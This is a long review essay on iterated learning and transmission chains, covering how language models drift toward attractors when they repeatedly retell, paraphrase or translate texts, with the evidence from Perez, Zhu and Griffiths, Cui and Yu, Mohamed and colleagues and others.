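In an experiment by Perfors and Navarro, participants learned nonsense words for 36 squares, in six sizes and six shades, and passed their versions on to the next person. In some chains the sizes fell into two separate groups, and in others the shades did. After 20 people, the words divided the squares along whichever dimension had the gap. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the words scored about 0.7 for matching the expected division and less than 0.1 for matching the other. Perfors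 and Navarro ran only two chains per condition and call the figures somewhat preliminary.

*Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) found that chains with a steady supply of fresh evidence accumulated knowledge when predecessors communicated how plausible they found different hypotheses, but not when learners merely observed their predecessors' behavior. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that communicating such beliefs cannot be a general requirement, because people must have accumulated some knowledge before they could do so. That is a good argument against strict necessity, though Bryson agrees that communicating beliefs speeds up accumulation.

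*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple procedure by which a population can accumulate evidence. Each person picks a random member of the previous generation and compares that member's belief with new evidence. The better the belief fits, the more likely the person is to adopt it. If they don't adopt it, they ask somebody else. In an infinitely large population, the share of people who hold each belief then equals the probability a Bayesian would give it after seeing the evidence from every generation. The model approximated a substantial part of the data from two experiments, in one of which 600 people classified cartoon gemstones in three networks of ten generations.

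These populations avoid the usual drift because the inherited belief replaces the prior, so nobody adds the same expectations again at each step. But the model assumes that people can see their predecessors' beliefs without distortion, which a chain of summaries doesn't allow. An agent would come closer to meeting this assumption if it recorded its confidence and the reasons for it as well as its conclusion.

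### Messages that have to be useful

The easiest language to learn would use the same word for everything, but people also need to be understood. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used simulations and laboratory experiments to argue that structured languages result from a trade-off between learning, which favors languages that people can compress, and communication, which favors languages that distinguish between meanings. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) dispute whether this takes several generations, having found structured languages in groups of four people who kept talking to one another without any newcomers. That disagreement matters little here because the need to communicate affects the outcome in both accounts.

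Suppose a reviewer compares each of the clerks' copies with the previous one and restores four out of five missing caveats, but ignores any that the clerks have added. For clerks who sample, the probability of losing a caveat falls from 0.15 to 0.03 per step, while the probability of gaining one stays at 0.05. In the long run, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03), or about 63%, of the copies contain the caveat, although the clerks still expect it in only 25%. A reviewer who mainly wanted shorter files could instead push the share below 25%.

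### Going back to the source

An agent that receives a handoff note can often reread the original request. The following illustration, with invented weights and no random noise, shows what difference this could make. Let *x*(*n*) be some property of the text after *n* steps, such as how confident it sounds on a ten-point scale. Each writer gives weight *a* to the text it has just received, *b* to the original, and the rest to its own expectation μ:

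*x*(*n* + 1) = *a*·*x*(*n*) + *b*·*x*(0) + (1 − *a* − *b*)μ

Once the chain has settled, *x*(*n* + 1) and *x*(*n*) are the same number, *x*\*. Substituting it on both sides and solving gives

*x*\* = [*b*·*x*(0) + (1 − *a* − *b*)μ] / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.2, μ = 5 and *x*(0) = 9, the chain converges to (1.8 + 1)/0.4 = 7. The table compares it with a chain that has no access to the original after the first step and puts the combined weight, *a* + *b* = 0.8, on the latest text.

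| Steps | Starts at 9, no access | Starts at 9, with access | Starts at 1, no access | Starts at 1, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Access to the original makes no difference at the first step, because the first writer has it in either case. An experiment with a single handoff would therefore not show the benefit. After 20 steps, the chains without access have converged to 5, while those with access remain four points apart, half the original difference. In general, the fraction of the difference that remains permanently is *b*/(1 − *a*). Even a small weight on the source helps, since with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.05, a fifth of the difference remains.

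Rereading the original stops the drift but doesn't undo it, as long as writers give any weight to their own expectations. An agent could instead discard the note every fifth step and start again from the original. In the example without access, the text that began at 9 would then never fall below 6.3. Neither method helps an agent that has a link to the source but doesn't open it, because its *b* is zero.

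### Predictions for chains of AI models

1. Chains that start from different texts end in the same place, provided that no model sees the original again. A gap that stops shrinking while it is still large would count against this, although at temperature zero it could simply mean that the chains have fallen into separate loops.

2. Vague content moves fastest. The prediction is wrong if "a sizable minority" and "31%" shift at the same rate. For a fair test, both have to begin equally far from the endpoint, because the pull grows with distance.

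3. The endpoint depends on the model and the instruction. It would be hard to maintain this if models with measurably different expectations all finished at the same point, whatever the prompt asked them to do. Similar endpoints alone are weaker evidence, as models trained on much the same text may have similar priors.

4. Access to the source halts the drift before it reaches the endpoint of chains without access, and texts that started apart stay apart. To refute this, one would need to see the two kinds of chain finish together even though the models had actually opened the source.

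5. Choosing the likeliest output exaggerates a bias. One can test this by running the same model at low and high temperature for many steps. If the low-temperature chains end no closer to the version the model favors, the prediction fails. The conflicting results on temperature from single summaries and paraphrases don't settle the matter, because they don't show where a long chain ends.

6. Rare content goes first, whether "rare" means that the models seldom expect it or that the text mentions it only once. Unusual details that outlast ordinary ones of the same length and importance would be evidence against this. That could well happen with a really striking oddity, if models treat surprising facts as the ones worth passing on.

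## Do language models have priors that a chain can reveal?

Testing whether chains of AI models move toward a prior requires knowing the prior. Zhu and Griffiths proposed measuring it by running iterated learning through a model's prompt. Their method gives believable answers for some everyday quantities, but for others, such as the bias of a coin, it can return a "prior" that comes from the procedure rather than the model.

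### Iterated learning inside a prompt

The method relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the lifespan task, the prompt gives GPT-4 the age of a random man, say 61, and asks what age he will reach. If GPT-4 answers 82, a program picks a random age between 1 and 82, say 23, and the next prompt gives only that age.

GPT-4 therefore does half of a learner's work. It supplies the hypothesis, while the program supplies the data, which means that the likelihood is known. If a man will live to age *L* and one meets him at a random moment, every age *t* up to *L* is equally likely, so *p*(*t* | *L*) = 1/*L*. Bayes' rule then gives

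*p*(*L* | *t*) ∝ *p*(*L*)/*L*, for *L* ≥ *t*

If GPT-4 draws its answers from this posterior, they will settle into *p*(*L*), its prior for lifespans.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at temperature 1 so that the answers would resemble random draws. Besides lifespans, they tested film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, baking times for cakes, the bias of a coin, and how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Earlier studies had run human chains on all of these. For the six everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, though Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 gave more realistic answers for the pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

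A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with the gene task by asking GPT-4 for new judgments based on different sample sizes. A Bayesian model with the recovered prior was only slightly more useful overall than one that assumed all strengths were equally likely. When the protein switched the gene on, their typical errors were 0.19 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the protein switched the gene off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26, although the recovered prior gave the higher correlation.

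### The coin that always lands heads

In the coin task, GPT-4 was told how many of 10 flips had come up heads and predicted the number in another 100. The program then used that prediction as the coin's new bias to simulate the next 10 flips. Over 12 steps, the predictions spread outward until most were close to 0% or 100% heads. Chains of human participants have produced the same U-shaped distribution. Taken literally as GPT-4's prior, this distribution would mean that almost every coin lands the same way every time.

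Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and only repeats the proportion it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 lead it to predict 70 in 100. The next 10 flips might contain 6 heads or 8, and the model repeats that instead. If *x* is the proportion of heads at one step and *x*′ the proportion at the next, then

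E[*x*′] = *x* and E[*x*′(1 − *x*′)] = 0.9 *x*(1 − *x*)

where E means the average over many chains. The average proportion never changes. But *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at one half and zero at either extreme, shrinks by a tenth per step, and after 12 steps only 28% of it remains. Once a chain reaches 10 heads out of 10, the model predicts 100 out of 100 and the simulated coin can never land tails again. All heads and all tails are both sinks, so copying alone produces the U shape.

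The end state of a copying chain depends on its starting value. For example, a chain that starts at 3 heads in 10 has a 30% chance of ending at all heads. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting value in six models.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Nearly all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Nearly all tails | No |
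| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | No |

GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the copying model, even at temperature 1. GPT-4o might also be copying most of the time, but it avoided predicting zero heads. This removes one of the two sinks, so every chain ends in the other and converges on a belief that probably doesn't reflect the model's prior. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so the U shape in its chains could still have either cause.

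For life expectancy, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting value. Cui and Yu conclude that the models were sampling, but the result doesn't establish this. The program draws a new random age at each step, so the starting value would stop affecting the chain even if the model gave one fixed answer for each age.

The same problem affects the most striking numbers in Zhu and Griffiths. They wanted to elicit GPT-4's priors about events it usually declines to speculate about. They gave it a year for the arrival of human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and drew the year for the next round at random between 2024 and the answer. The median settled at 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

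GPT-4 could produce a median of 2042 from any starting point without having any view about the date, if it always added a fixed gap of nine and a half years. With a gap of *g* years and answers that lie *m* years after 2024 on average, the next random year lies *m*/2 years after 2024 on average, so *m* = *m*/2 + *g* and *m* = 2*g*. The median is a little lower, at about 1.9*g*. GPT-4's answers probably varied more than this, but we can't tell from the endpoint whether they reflected a belief about the date or only about the gap. Sending the same prompt many times would help, because a model that samples from its posterior should give widely different lifespans for a 23-year-old instead of always answering 78.

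### Earlier chains with BERT

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) used chains to study BERT's expectations about language itself. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. At each step, a program blanked out one randomly chosen token and replaced it with one sampled from BERT's predictions, which were based on the rest of the sentence. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

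Yamakoshi and colleagues started chains from 20 Wikipedia sentences, half of them probable according to BERT and half improbable, and found that the chains soon began to mix. But some could get stuck. In "Papua New Guinea", any two of the words make the third almost certain, so the phrase hardly ever changes. To free such chains, the researchers gave each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping the sentence and starting again. About 63% of chains would be wiped at least once during the first 1,000 rounds, which were discarded. The wipes alone would therefore reduce the first sentence's influence on the final samples to some extent.

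BERT's training text was available for comparison, which is rare for newer models. The chains' word frequencies resembled it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But the chains' sentences had more nouns, names, noun phrases and parentheses than the training text, fewer verbs, prepositions and contractions, and slightly simpler grammar. People rated the short sentences about 10 points less natural than Wikipedia sentences on a 100-point scale, and some were odd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

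BERT may not have a single prior over sentences for a chain to reveal. It learns to fill each blank separately, so its probabilities for different blanks may contradict one another. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, point out that a chain still has exactly one stationary distribution as long as every possible replacement has some probability. A unique stationary distribution can therefore be a compromise between contradictory probabilities, and updating the blanks in a different order can change it.

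Such a compromise can still contain real knowledge. Choi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether proposed answers to math problems were correct, 64 at a time. It was right 79% of the time when it judged each answer once, in random order, and 89% when it repeatedly reconsidered each verdict in light of the others.

### Planting a bias

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume that all models share a prior *P*₀(*h*) and that each one picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. They prove that a long enough chain settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of *P*₀. If a check between steps rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among the rest. Because each model always picks the most probable hypothesis, a slight preference can become a certainty. If the prior has several peaks, the starting point may determine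 which one the chain reaches.

Ren and colleagues apply this to language models by arguing that a model reading examples from a copy of itself in effect picks the most likely rule behind them, then writes new examples from that rule. This requires more than approximately Bayesian in-context learning, because a Bayesian learner could instead sample a rule in proportion to its probability, and would then sometimes pass on less likely rules.

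A test of the theory used a puzzle about five objects and a light. Each object turns the light on, doesn't, or has an undetermined effect, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. A model read a few examples, guessed the rule and wrote new examples for the next model. As the theory predicts, the models' probabilities gradually concentrated on a single rule, and did so faster at lower temperatures.

Ren and colleagues could not measure the prior directly, because the task needs at least one example in the prompt, so they planted a bias instead. They renamed the fifth object "screen" and added sentences such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. These sentences made "screen: off" a more likely phrase but gave no information about the rule. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the screen, the probability of "screen: off" rose to nearly 1 under five of the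 six versions of the prompt. Stronger evidence slowed the rise. Like the fish-farm training in Xu and Griffiths, the planted sentences moved the expectation in a known direction, and the chains shifted the same way. However, the planted sentence was in every prompt, so the models may have been following an instruction each time.

Another experiment added a check of the rule against eight original examples at each step. For one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 5.6 of the eight examples without checking, 6.6 when the model checked its own work and 7.4 when an external program did. But the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" also rose, from 80% without checking to 95% with self-checking and 100% with the external check. The original examples fitted either setting of the screen, so the check could not correct the bias. None of the four models tested was less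 biased with the external check than with no check. Access to the source can thus correct errors that contradict it, but a model's expectations still determine whatever the source leaves open.

The theory did less well on a freer task, in which a model read 20 acronyms and wrote 20 more for the next round. The share of acronyms that are also common words grew, as one would expect if models favor frequent words. It reached 93 to 98% in chains that started with 4 to 10 such acronyms, but only 44% in chains that started with 2. The latter chains may have needed more rounds or been moving toward a different peak. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the same theory to models fine-tuned on generated text.

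### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Coin flips are useful here too, because the correct Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured models' expectations without a chain, from how they would complete 50 phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favored heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. When the prompt listed actual flips, the models' predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older flips counted for less.

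In the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ, slightly below 1, so the total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). If γ were 0.9, a hundred flips would carry no more weight than ten undiscounted flips. In a chain of such learners, adding more examples to each message would soon stop slowing the drift.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached a more negative conclusion with a test that is closer to what happens in a chain. Data that a model has made up contain no new information, so reading them should not change a Bayesian's predictions on average. In symbols,

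*p*(*z*ₙ₊₁ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = *p*(*z*ₙ₊ₖ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ)

for every *k*, where the model itself generates the values in between. They gave models 50 flips and let them generate more. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, violations were more common. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

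These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, who tested how models respond to outside evidence. A model could handle such evidence reasonably well and still drift when it reads its own output. In a relay, every model after the first reads only model output, so this drift matters more here than how well models handle outside evidence.

Models can also update by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one at a time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian with no initial preference would put the probability of heads at 76/102, or about 0.75. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones frequently went too far toward 0 or 1. In a chain, staying too close to one half would look like a prior for fair coins, and going too far would look like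 a prior for trick coins, but neither error has to come from an expectation about coins. None of these three papers tested the strongest models of 2026, which may update more accurately.

On this evidence, Perez and colleagues are right to call the endpoints of chains attractors, because calling them priors would also make a claim about what causes them.

### Telling a prior from other attractors

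Starting chains far apart is a necessary check, and it revealed the copying in GPT-4o mini. But chains that follow a fixed rule or end in a single sink would also pass it.

Measuring the prior separately from the chain is more informative. For coin flips, the average answer in a long chain should exactly equal the probability of heads a Bayesian model gives before seeing any flips, because both equal the average of its prior. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 both favored heads, but Cui and Yu's chains ended up favoring tails for Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because the prompts and the Llama model sizes differed. A fair test would run both measurements on the same model with closely matched prompts.

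For a relay of texts, one could ask the model to write many passages on the same topic without a source, and see whether they score about the same as the relay's final texts. But direct requests have their own distortions. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, one at a time, the results were far from uniform, and the instruction-tuned version had additional biases. It would be safer to elicit the prior in several ways and check that the answers agree.

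Running the same chain with a different model tests whether the procedure alone determines the endpoint. In the coin task it did not, because six models given the same prompt ended in several different places. This comparison is better evidence about priors if separate measurements have already shown that the two models' priors differ. Otherwise, the endpoints might differ only because one model avoids answering "0".

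Changing the instruction tests how stable the endpoint is. If a small rewording moves the endpoint a long way, the endpoint is weak evidence of the model's general expectations. An expectation planted in the prompt should move it in a direction chosen beforehand, as in the screen experiment. If the endpoint doesn't move, the result is harder to interpret, because some models ignore expectations stated in the prompt, as Gupta's base models did with biased coins.

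Finally, the model that scores the texts should not share the bias under study. BERT gave some of its best scores to degenerate, repetitive sentences, and scored Wikipedia sentences much lower even though people found them more natural. If BERT had been the only judge, the chains' worst failures would have looked like improvements. Perez and colleagues avoided this by using separate tools, including a toxicity classifier, a character count and a readability formula based on sentence length and difficult words. Some properties, such as how confident a text sounds, may need a language model as the judge. People should then rate some of the first and last texts too, because a judge that gives middling scores to everything would make chains seem to converge when they had not.

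## What happens to a text when models retell it to one another?

A lifespan or a coin's bias is a single number, but a text has many properties. As models retell it, one property, such as tone, can stabilize while another, such as the exact wording, keeps changing. Researchers disagree in some cases only apparently, because they measured different properties of the retold texts.

### Which details survive

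Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran five preregistered experiments on ChatGPT-3 using material from earlier studies of people. Like people, the model favored details that were social, negative, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes, or biologically impossible. This last preference counts against the prediction that rare content disappears first. Bartlett's participants had dropped or replaced much of the supernatural content in "The War of the Ghosts", but strange details can apparently outlast ordinary ones if they are striking enough.

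Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of the original content each retelling kept, so their result describes how some kinds of content are lost faster than others. This uneven loss can change what a story conveys even if no model adds anything. Suppose a story has ten good and ten bad details, and each retelling keeps 80% of the good ones and 90% of the bad. After five retellings, about 3.3 good details and 5.9 bad ones remain, so a balanced story has become mostly negative.

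Models do add words, however. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024), which took new material into account, 1,068 people rated the emotions in the retellings, and the ratings stayed stable. The paper suggests that people and ChatGPT may both keep certain negative details while adding content that balances them. If so, counting only the surviving details would show a negative drift that readers of the whole story might not notice.

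### Fifty retellings under three instructions

Perez and colleagues scored whole texts instead of counting details. They chose 20 human-written texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They passed each text along a chain of 50 copies of one model, and ran each chain five times. They did this with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

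One of the comments came from a veteran who called someone an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard" for sneering at the veteran's combat experience. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it had become a calm note ending a friendship because the other person wouldn't apologize. The "inspiration" chain ended as a sermon on empathy and authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain as a tribute to a dead friend. Even the rephrasing chain added something new, since the veteran had denied that the two were friends.

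Perez and colleagues summarized 1,800 such chains with the straight-line fit described earlier, which treats all 50 retellings as a single step. An attractor's strength is therefore the share of the original differences between texts that disappears in 50 retellings. A loss of only 3.2% per retelling would be enough to produce a strength of 0.8, because about 0.2 of the differences would remain after 50 retellings (0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.2).

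The fitted line implied convergence in all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from only the first 10 retellings. By the 50th retelling, the texts had moved toward the predicted positions, though this was a judgment by eye.

Freer instructions produced stronger attraction. On the scale from 0 to 1, attraction was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase", and 0.04 to 0.24 higher for "take inspiration" (95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of a margin of error). A separate test of Llama 3 8B, with prompts asking for changes from "very minor" to "radical", showed the same pattern for every property except length. The theory predicts this, since a freer task leaves more for the model to fill in. But "continue" is an odd kind of retelling, because the second model sees only the continuation, not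 the original, and isn't asked to preserve anything.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, exceeding those for positivity and difficulty by roughly 0.13 to 0.36 and those for length by 0.24 to 0.47. Its endpoint was close to zero, the bottom of the scale, so a text could reach it just by losing its insults. Positivity is a better test because texts can start on either side of its endpoint, whereas no text can start below zero toxicity and rise. The "rephrase" instruction largely preserved the original spread of positivity. The two freer instructions changed the spread more and raised the attractor by 0.09 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

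Fitting a straight line can also give a wrong picture of where texts end up. With both Llama 3 models, the texts split into two clusters, one more positive than the other, so the fitted attractor could lie between them, at a value few texts have. For length and difficulty, Perez and colleagues found no significant differences between models in the attractors' positions, but their test could hardly have found any. They assumed in advance that such differences would be no more than a few units, which for length means a few characters, and the resulting intervals are about as wide as that assumption alone would make them.

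Some chains seemed stable and then changed abruptly. In one, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to players with disabilities. The text had 12 hashtags at one step and 283 at the next, and by step 45 it was almost entirely hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues filtered out these hashtags before their main analysis, so the published attractors don't reflect such episodes.

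Testing only one retelling can also give the wrong ranking of models for a longer chain. When the models were told to "take inspiration" from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

### Facts in translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three sources: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They scored the results with FActScore, the share of a text's separate facts that a reference supports. The reference was the original passage, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge.

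A text that only lost facts would keep a perfect score, because everything left in it would still be true. A falling score therefore means the chain changed or invented content. The table shows the average change in score for the news articles.

| Language in between | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
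| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be simple averages over 100 round trips, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.018 a hundred times. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet too, so the script alone doesn't explain the ranking. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text in the languages that did worst.

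When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, the score was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. With only French and Thai, it was 0.063 after ten rounds and also reached 0.04. In both cases, almost nothing in the final texts was true of the originals. The longer route may have lowered the score faster because each round contained five translations instead of three.

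One news story shows what such a score can mean. In the original, slabs fell off a lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000, and the lorry driver had to pay a fine. After Llama had translated the story into Thai and back ten times, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50 round trips, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock struck it, and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation went to a small car. The number stayed the same throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

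The explosion wasn't in the source, so this chain added information as well as losing it. It is less clear whether the text moved toward Llama's priors. "Rock" is a more common word than "slab", and dollars are more common than pounds in much English text, but a car receiving compensation is unusual in a news story. Mohamed and colleagues measured how far texts moved from their sources but did not test whether different stories ended up alike, so their results are good evidence of distortion but weak evidence of an attractor.

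The damage also depended on the settings. In tests with Llama and 30 news articles translated through French, the score fell slightly during the first two round trips at a temperature near zero and then stopped changing. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. Prompts that explicitly forbade adding, omitting or modifying details preserved more than a bare request to translate. Rephrasing in English also damaged the facts, though more steadily, and chains that mixed three models did worst. Agents that relay short task facts can lose almost nothing, so none of these rates applies to every case of passing text through a model.

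### A more formal and more certain tone

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) looked at smaller shifts in language during translation. It followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 round trips, in 17 combinations of languages, models and chain layouts. Hedges became rarer. Evidential markers, which point to a source or to evidence, and factive markers, which present a claim as true ("she knows that it rained"), became more common. A tentative claim could therefore end up sounding established.

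The articles also became more formal. Formal words for degree replaced informal ones, and nouns increasingly replaced verbs, as when "the council decided" becomes "the council's decision". Active sentences declined, and passive sentences that named the responsible party with "by" declined disproportionately, so a reader of the last version would find it harder to tell who did what.

Deletion could explain the missing hedges and "by" phrases, but it does not explain well why formal words replaced informal ones, so the study shows drift as well as loss. The study does not establish convergence, because every chain began with the same kind of text. Establishing it would require a second set of chains that began with a different kind, such as legal contracts, which might become less formal.

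### Loops and endless rewording

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The wording mostly went back and forth instead of moving further and further from the original. In a sentence about the filibuster, for example, GPT-4o mini changed "In this way" to "In this manner" and then back.

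They measured this with

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

where *T*ᵢ is the text after *i* paraphrases and *d* is the share of characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other. Perfect alternation gives τ = 1. For English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A text that never changed would score 1 as well, but successive versions differed more than versions two steps apart, so the models really were alternating.

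The likely reason is that a paraphrase has to differ from its input, and if B is a model's most likely paraphrase of A, then A may well be its most likely paraphrase of B. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by also showing the model the text before its input and requiring the paraphrase to differ from both. The chains then repeated every three steps. Translating a text into another language and back produced similar cycles, as did repeatedly polishing a text.

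The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. They also found that the text became steadily more predictable to Llama 3 8B, even when other models had written it, and concluded that different models gravitate toward a shared statistical optimum. A shared optimum would be good evidence of a common prior, but they measured how predictable each paraphrase was *given the one before it*. Once a chain only swaps a few synonyms at each step, any model can easily predict the next version from the last, however unusual the sentence is. A better test would measure how probable the final sentences are on their own.

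Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, looked for exact repetition. When models always took the most probable token (temperature zero), most chains fell into a small loop within a few steps. Given the sentence "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". A different starting sentence would lead to yet another loop. The theory allows these separate loops at temperature zero, so the chains repeat themselves without converging.

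With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini for 500 steps on each of 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news. Depending on the source, the average number of different sentences per chain was 24 to 31 in the first 50 steps and 104 to 163 in all 500. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence they had not produced before.

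This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that cycles survived higher temperatures. However, Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single character differed, while τ measures resemblance. If a chain alternated between two sentence patterns and occasionally changed a synonym, τ would show a cycle, but Geng and colleagues' method would keep counting new sentences. Wang and colleagues also generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which removes much of the randomness.

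A chain that has reached a stationary distribution can still produce new wording, so Geng and colleagues checked whether the sentence frequencies had settled. From the first half of each 500-step chain, they estimated how often the model moved from one common sentence to another, and calculated the long-run frequencies that these moves implied. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, the predicted frequencies differed from those in the second half by 0.31 to 0.41. The frequencies observed in the first half were closer, differing by 0.25 to 0.33. They conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 steps. The wording of a single sentence may take far longer to reach equilibrium than a broad property such as toxicity, which Perez and colleagues saw level off quickly.

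The loops also help explain the effects of temperature. A chain at temperature zero soon gets stuck in a loop, often close to where it began, so it keeps most of its facts. Randomness lets it escape. Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature strengthened the attraction when Llama 3 8B rephrased or took inspiration from texts, but not when it continued them. These results leave open whether choosing the most likely output exaggerates a bias, because a chain that gets stuck near its source never reaches the version the model's prior makes most likely.

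### How much of this is the model's own bias?

All of these chains included an instruction, which may explain some of the result. In the telephone game that *The PIMMUR Principles* reran, messages lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer included a request for accuracy. A third version of the prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to pass the message on "as inaccurately as possible". Each version had 100 chains (20 texts, five runs each), and a separate program scored how close each message stayed to the original in meaning.

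Removing the request for accuracy sped up the decay by about 0.011 per retelling on a scale with a maximum of 1, or roughly 0.16 over 15 agents. The chains without the request did not differ significantly from the ones that were supposed to be inaccurate (*P* = 0.079). This doesn't show that a model with no guidance on accuracy does as badly as one trying to get things wrong, because the result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

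*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the version without the request as revealing the model's "intrinsic transmission bias". This goes too far, because "relay the message" is also an instruction, and a model might take it as a request for the gist. Every relay needs a prompt, so none can show what the model does by itself. The same caution applies to Perez and colleagues. Their "rephrase" prompt required models to keep the meaning, so their chains may understate how much a text changes without that requirement.

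The exact phrasing of a prompt seems to matter much less than its goal. Perez and colleagues wrote five versions of each instruction for Llama 3 8B and got similar attractors across the five versions of each. A claim about a model's own bias should therefore hold up under instructions with different goals. The bias toward low toxicity does, since the toxicity endpoint moved by less than 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale between the three instructions. The bias toward positivity holds up less well, because the freer instructions clearly raised the positivity endpoint.

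*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticizes such studies because their agents merely paraphrase a message, without the memories and beliefs through which people filter a rumor. This is a fair objection to using the chains as models of human society, but a weak one to using them as models of AI pipelines, where a model often receives a text with no memory of anything before it.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini are far behind the systems of late 2026. Newer or larger models may distort less, and the older results contain hints of this. Attraction was weaker in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, and weaker in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5. Few tests have used recent models. Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, and some sentences still came back word for word. Ghafouri and Ferrara used Gemini 3.0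 Flash and found that texts converged on a shared default of moderate confidence and muted emotion, so attraction has not disappeared in newer models.

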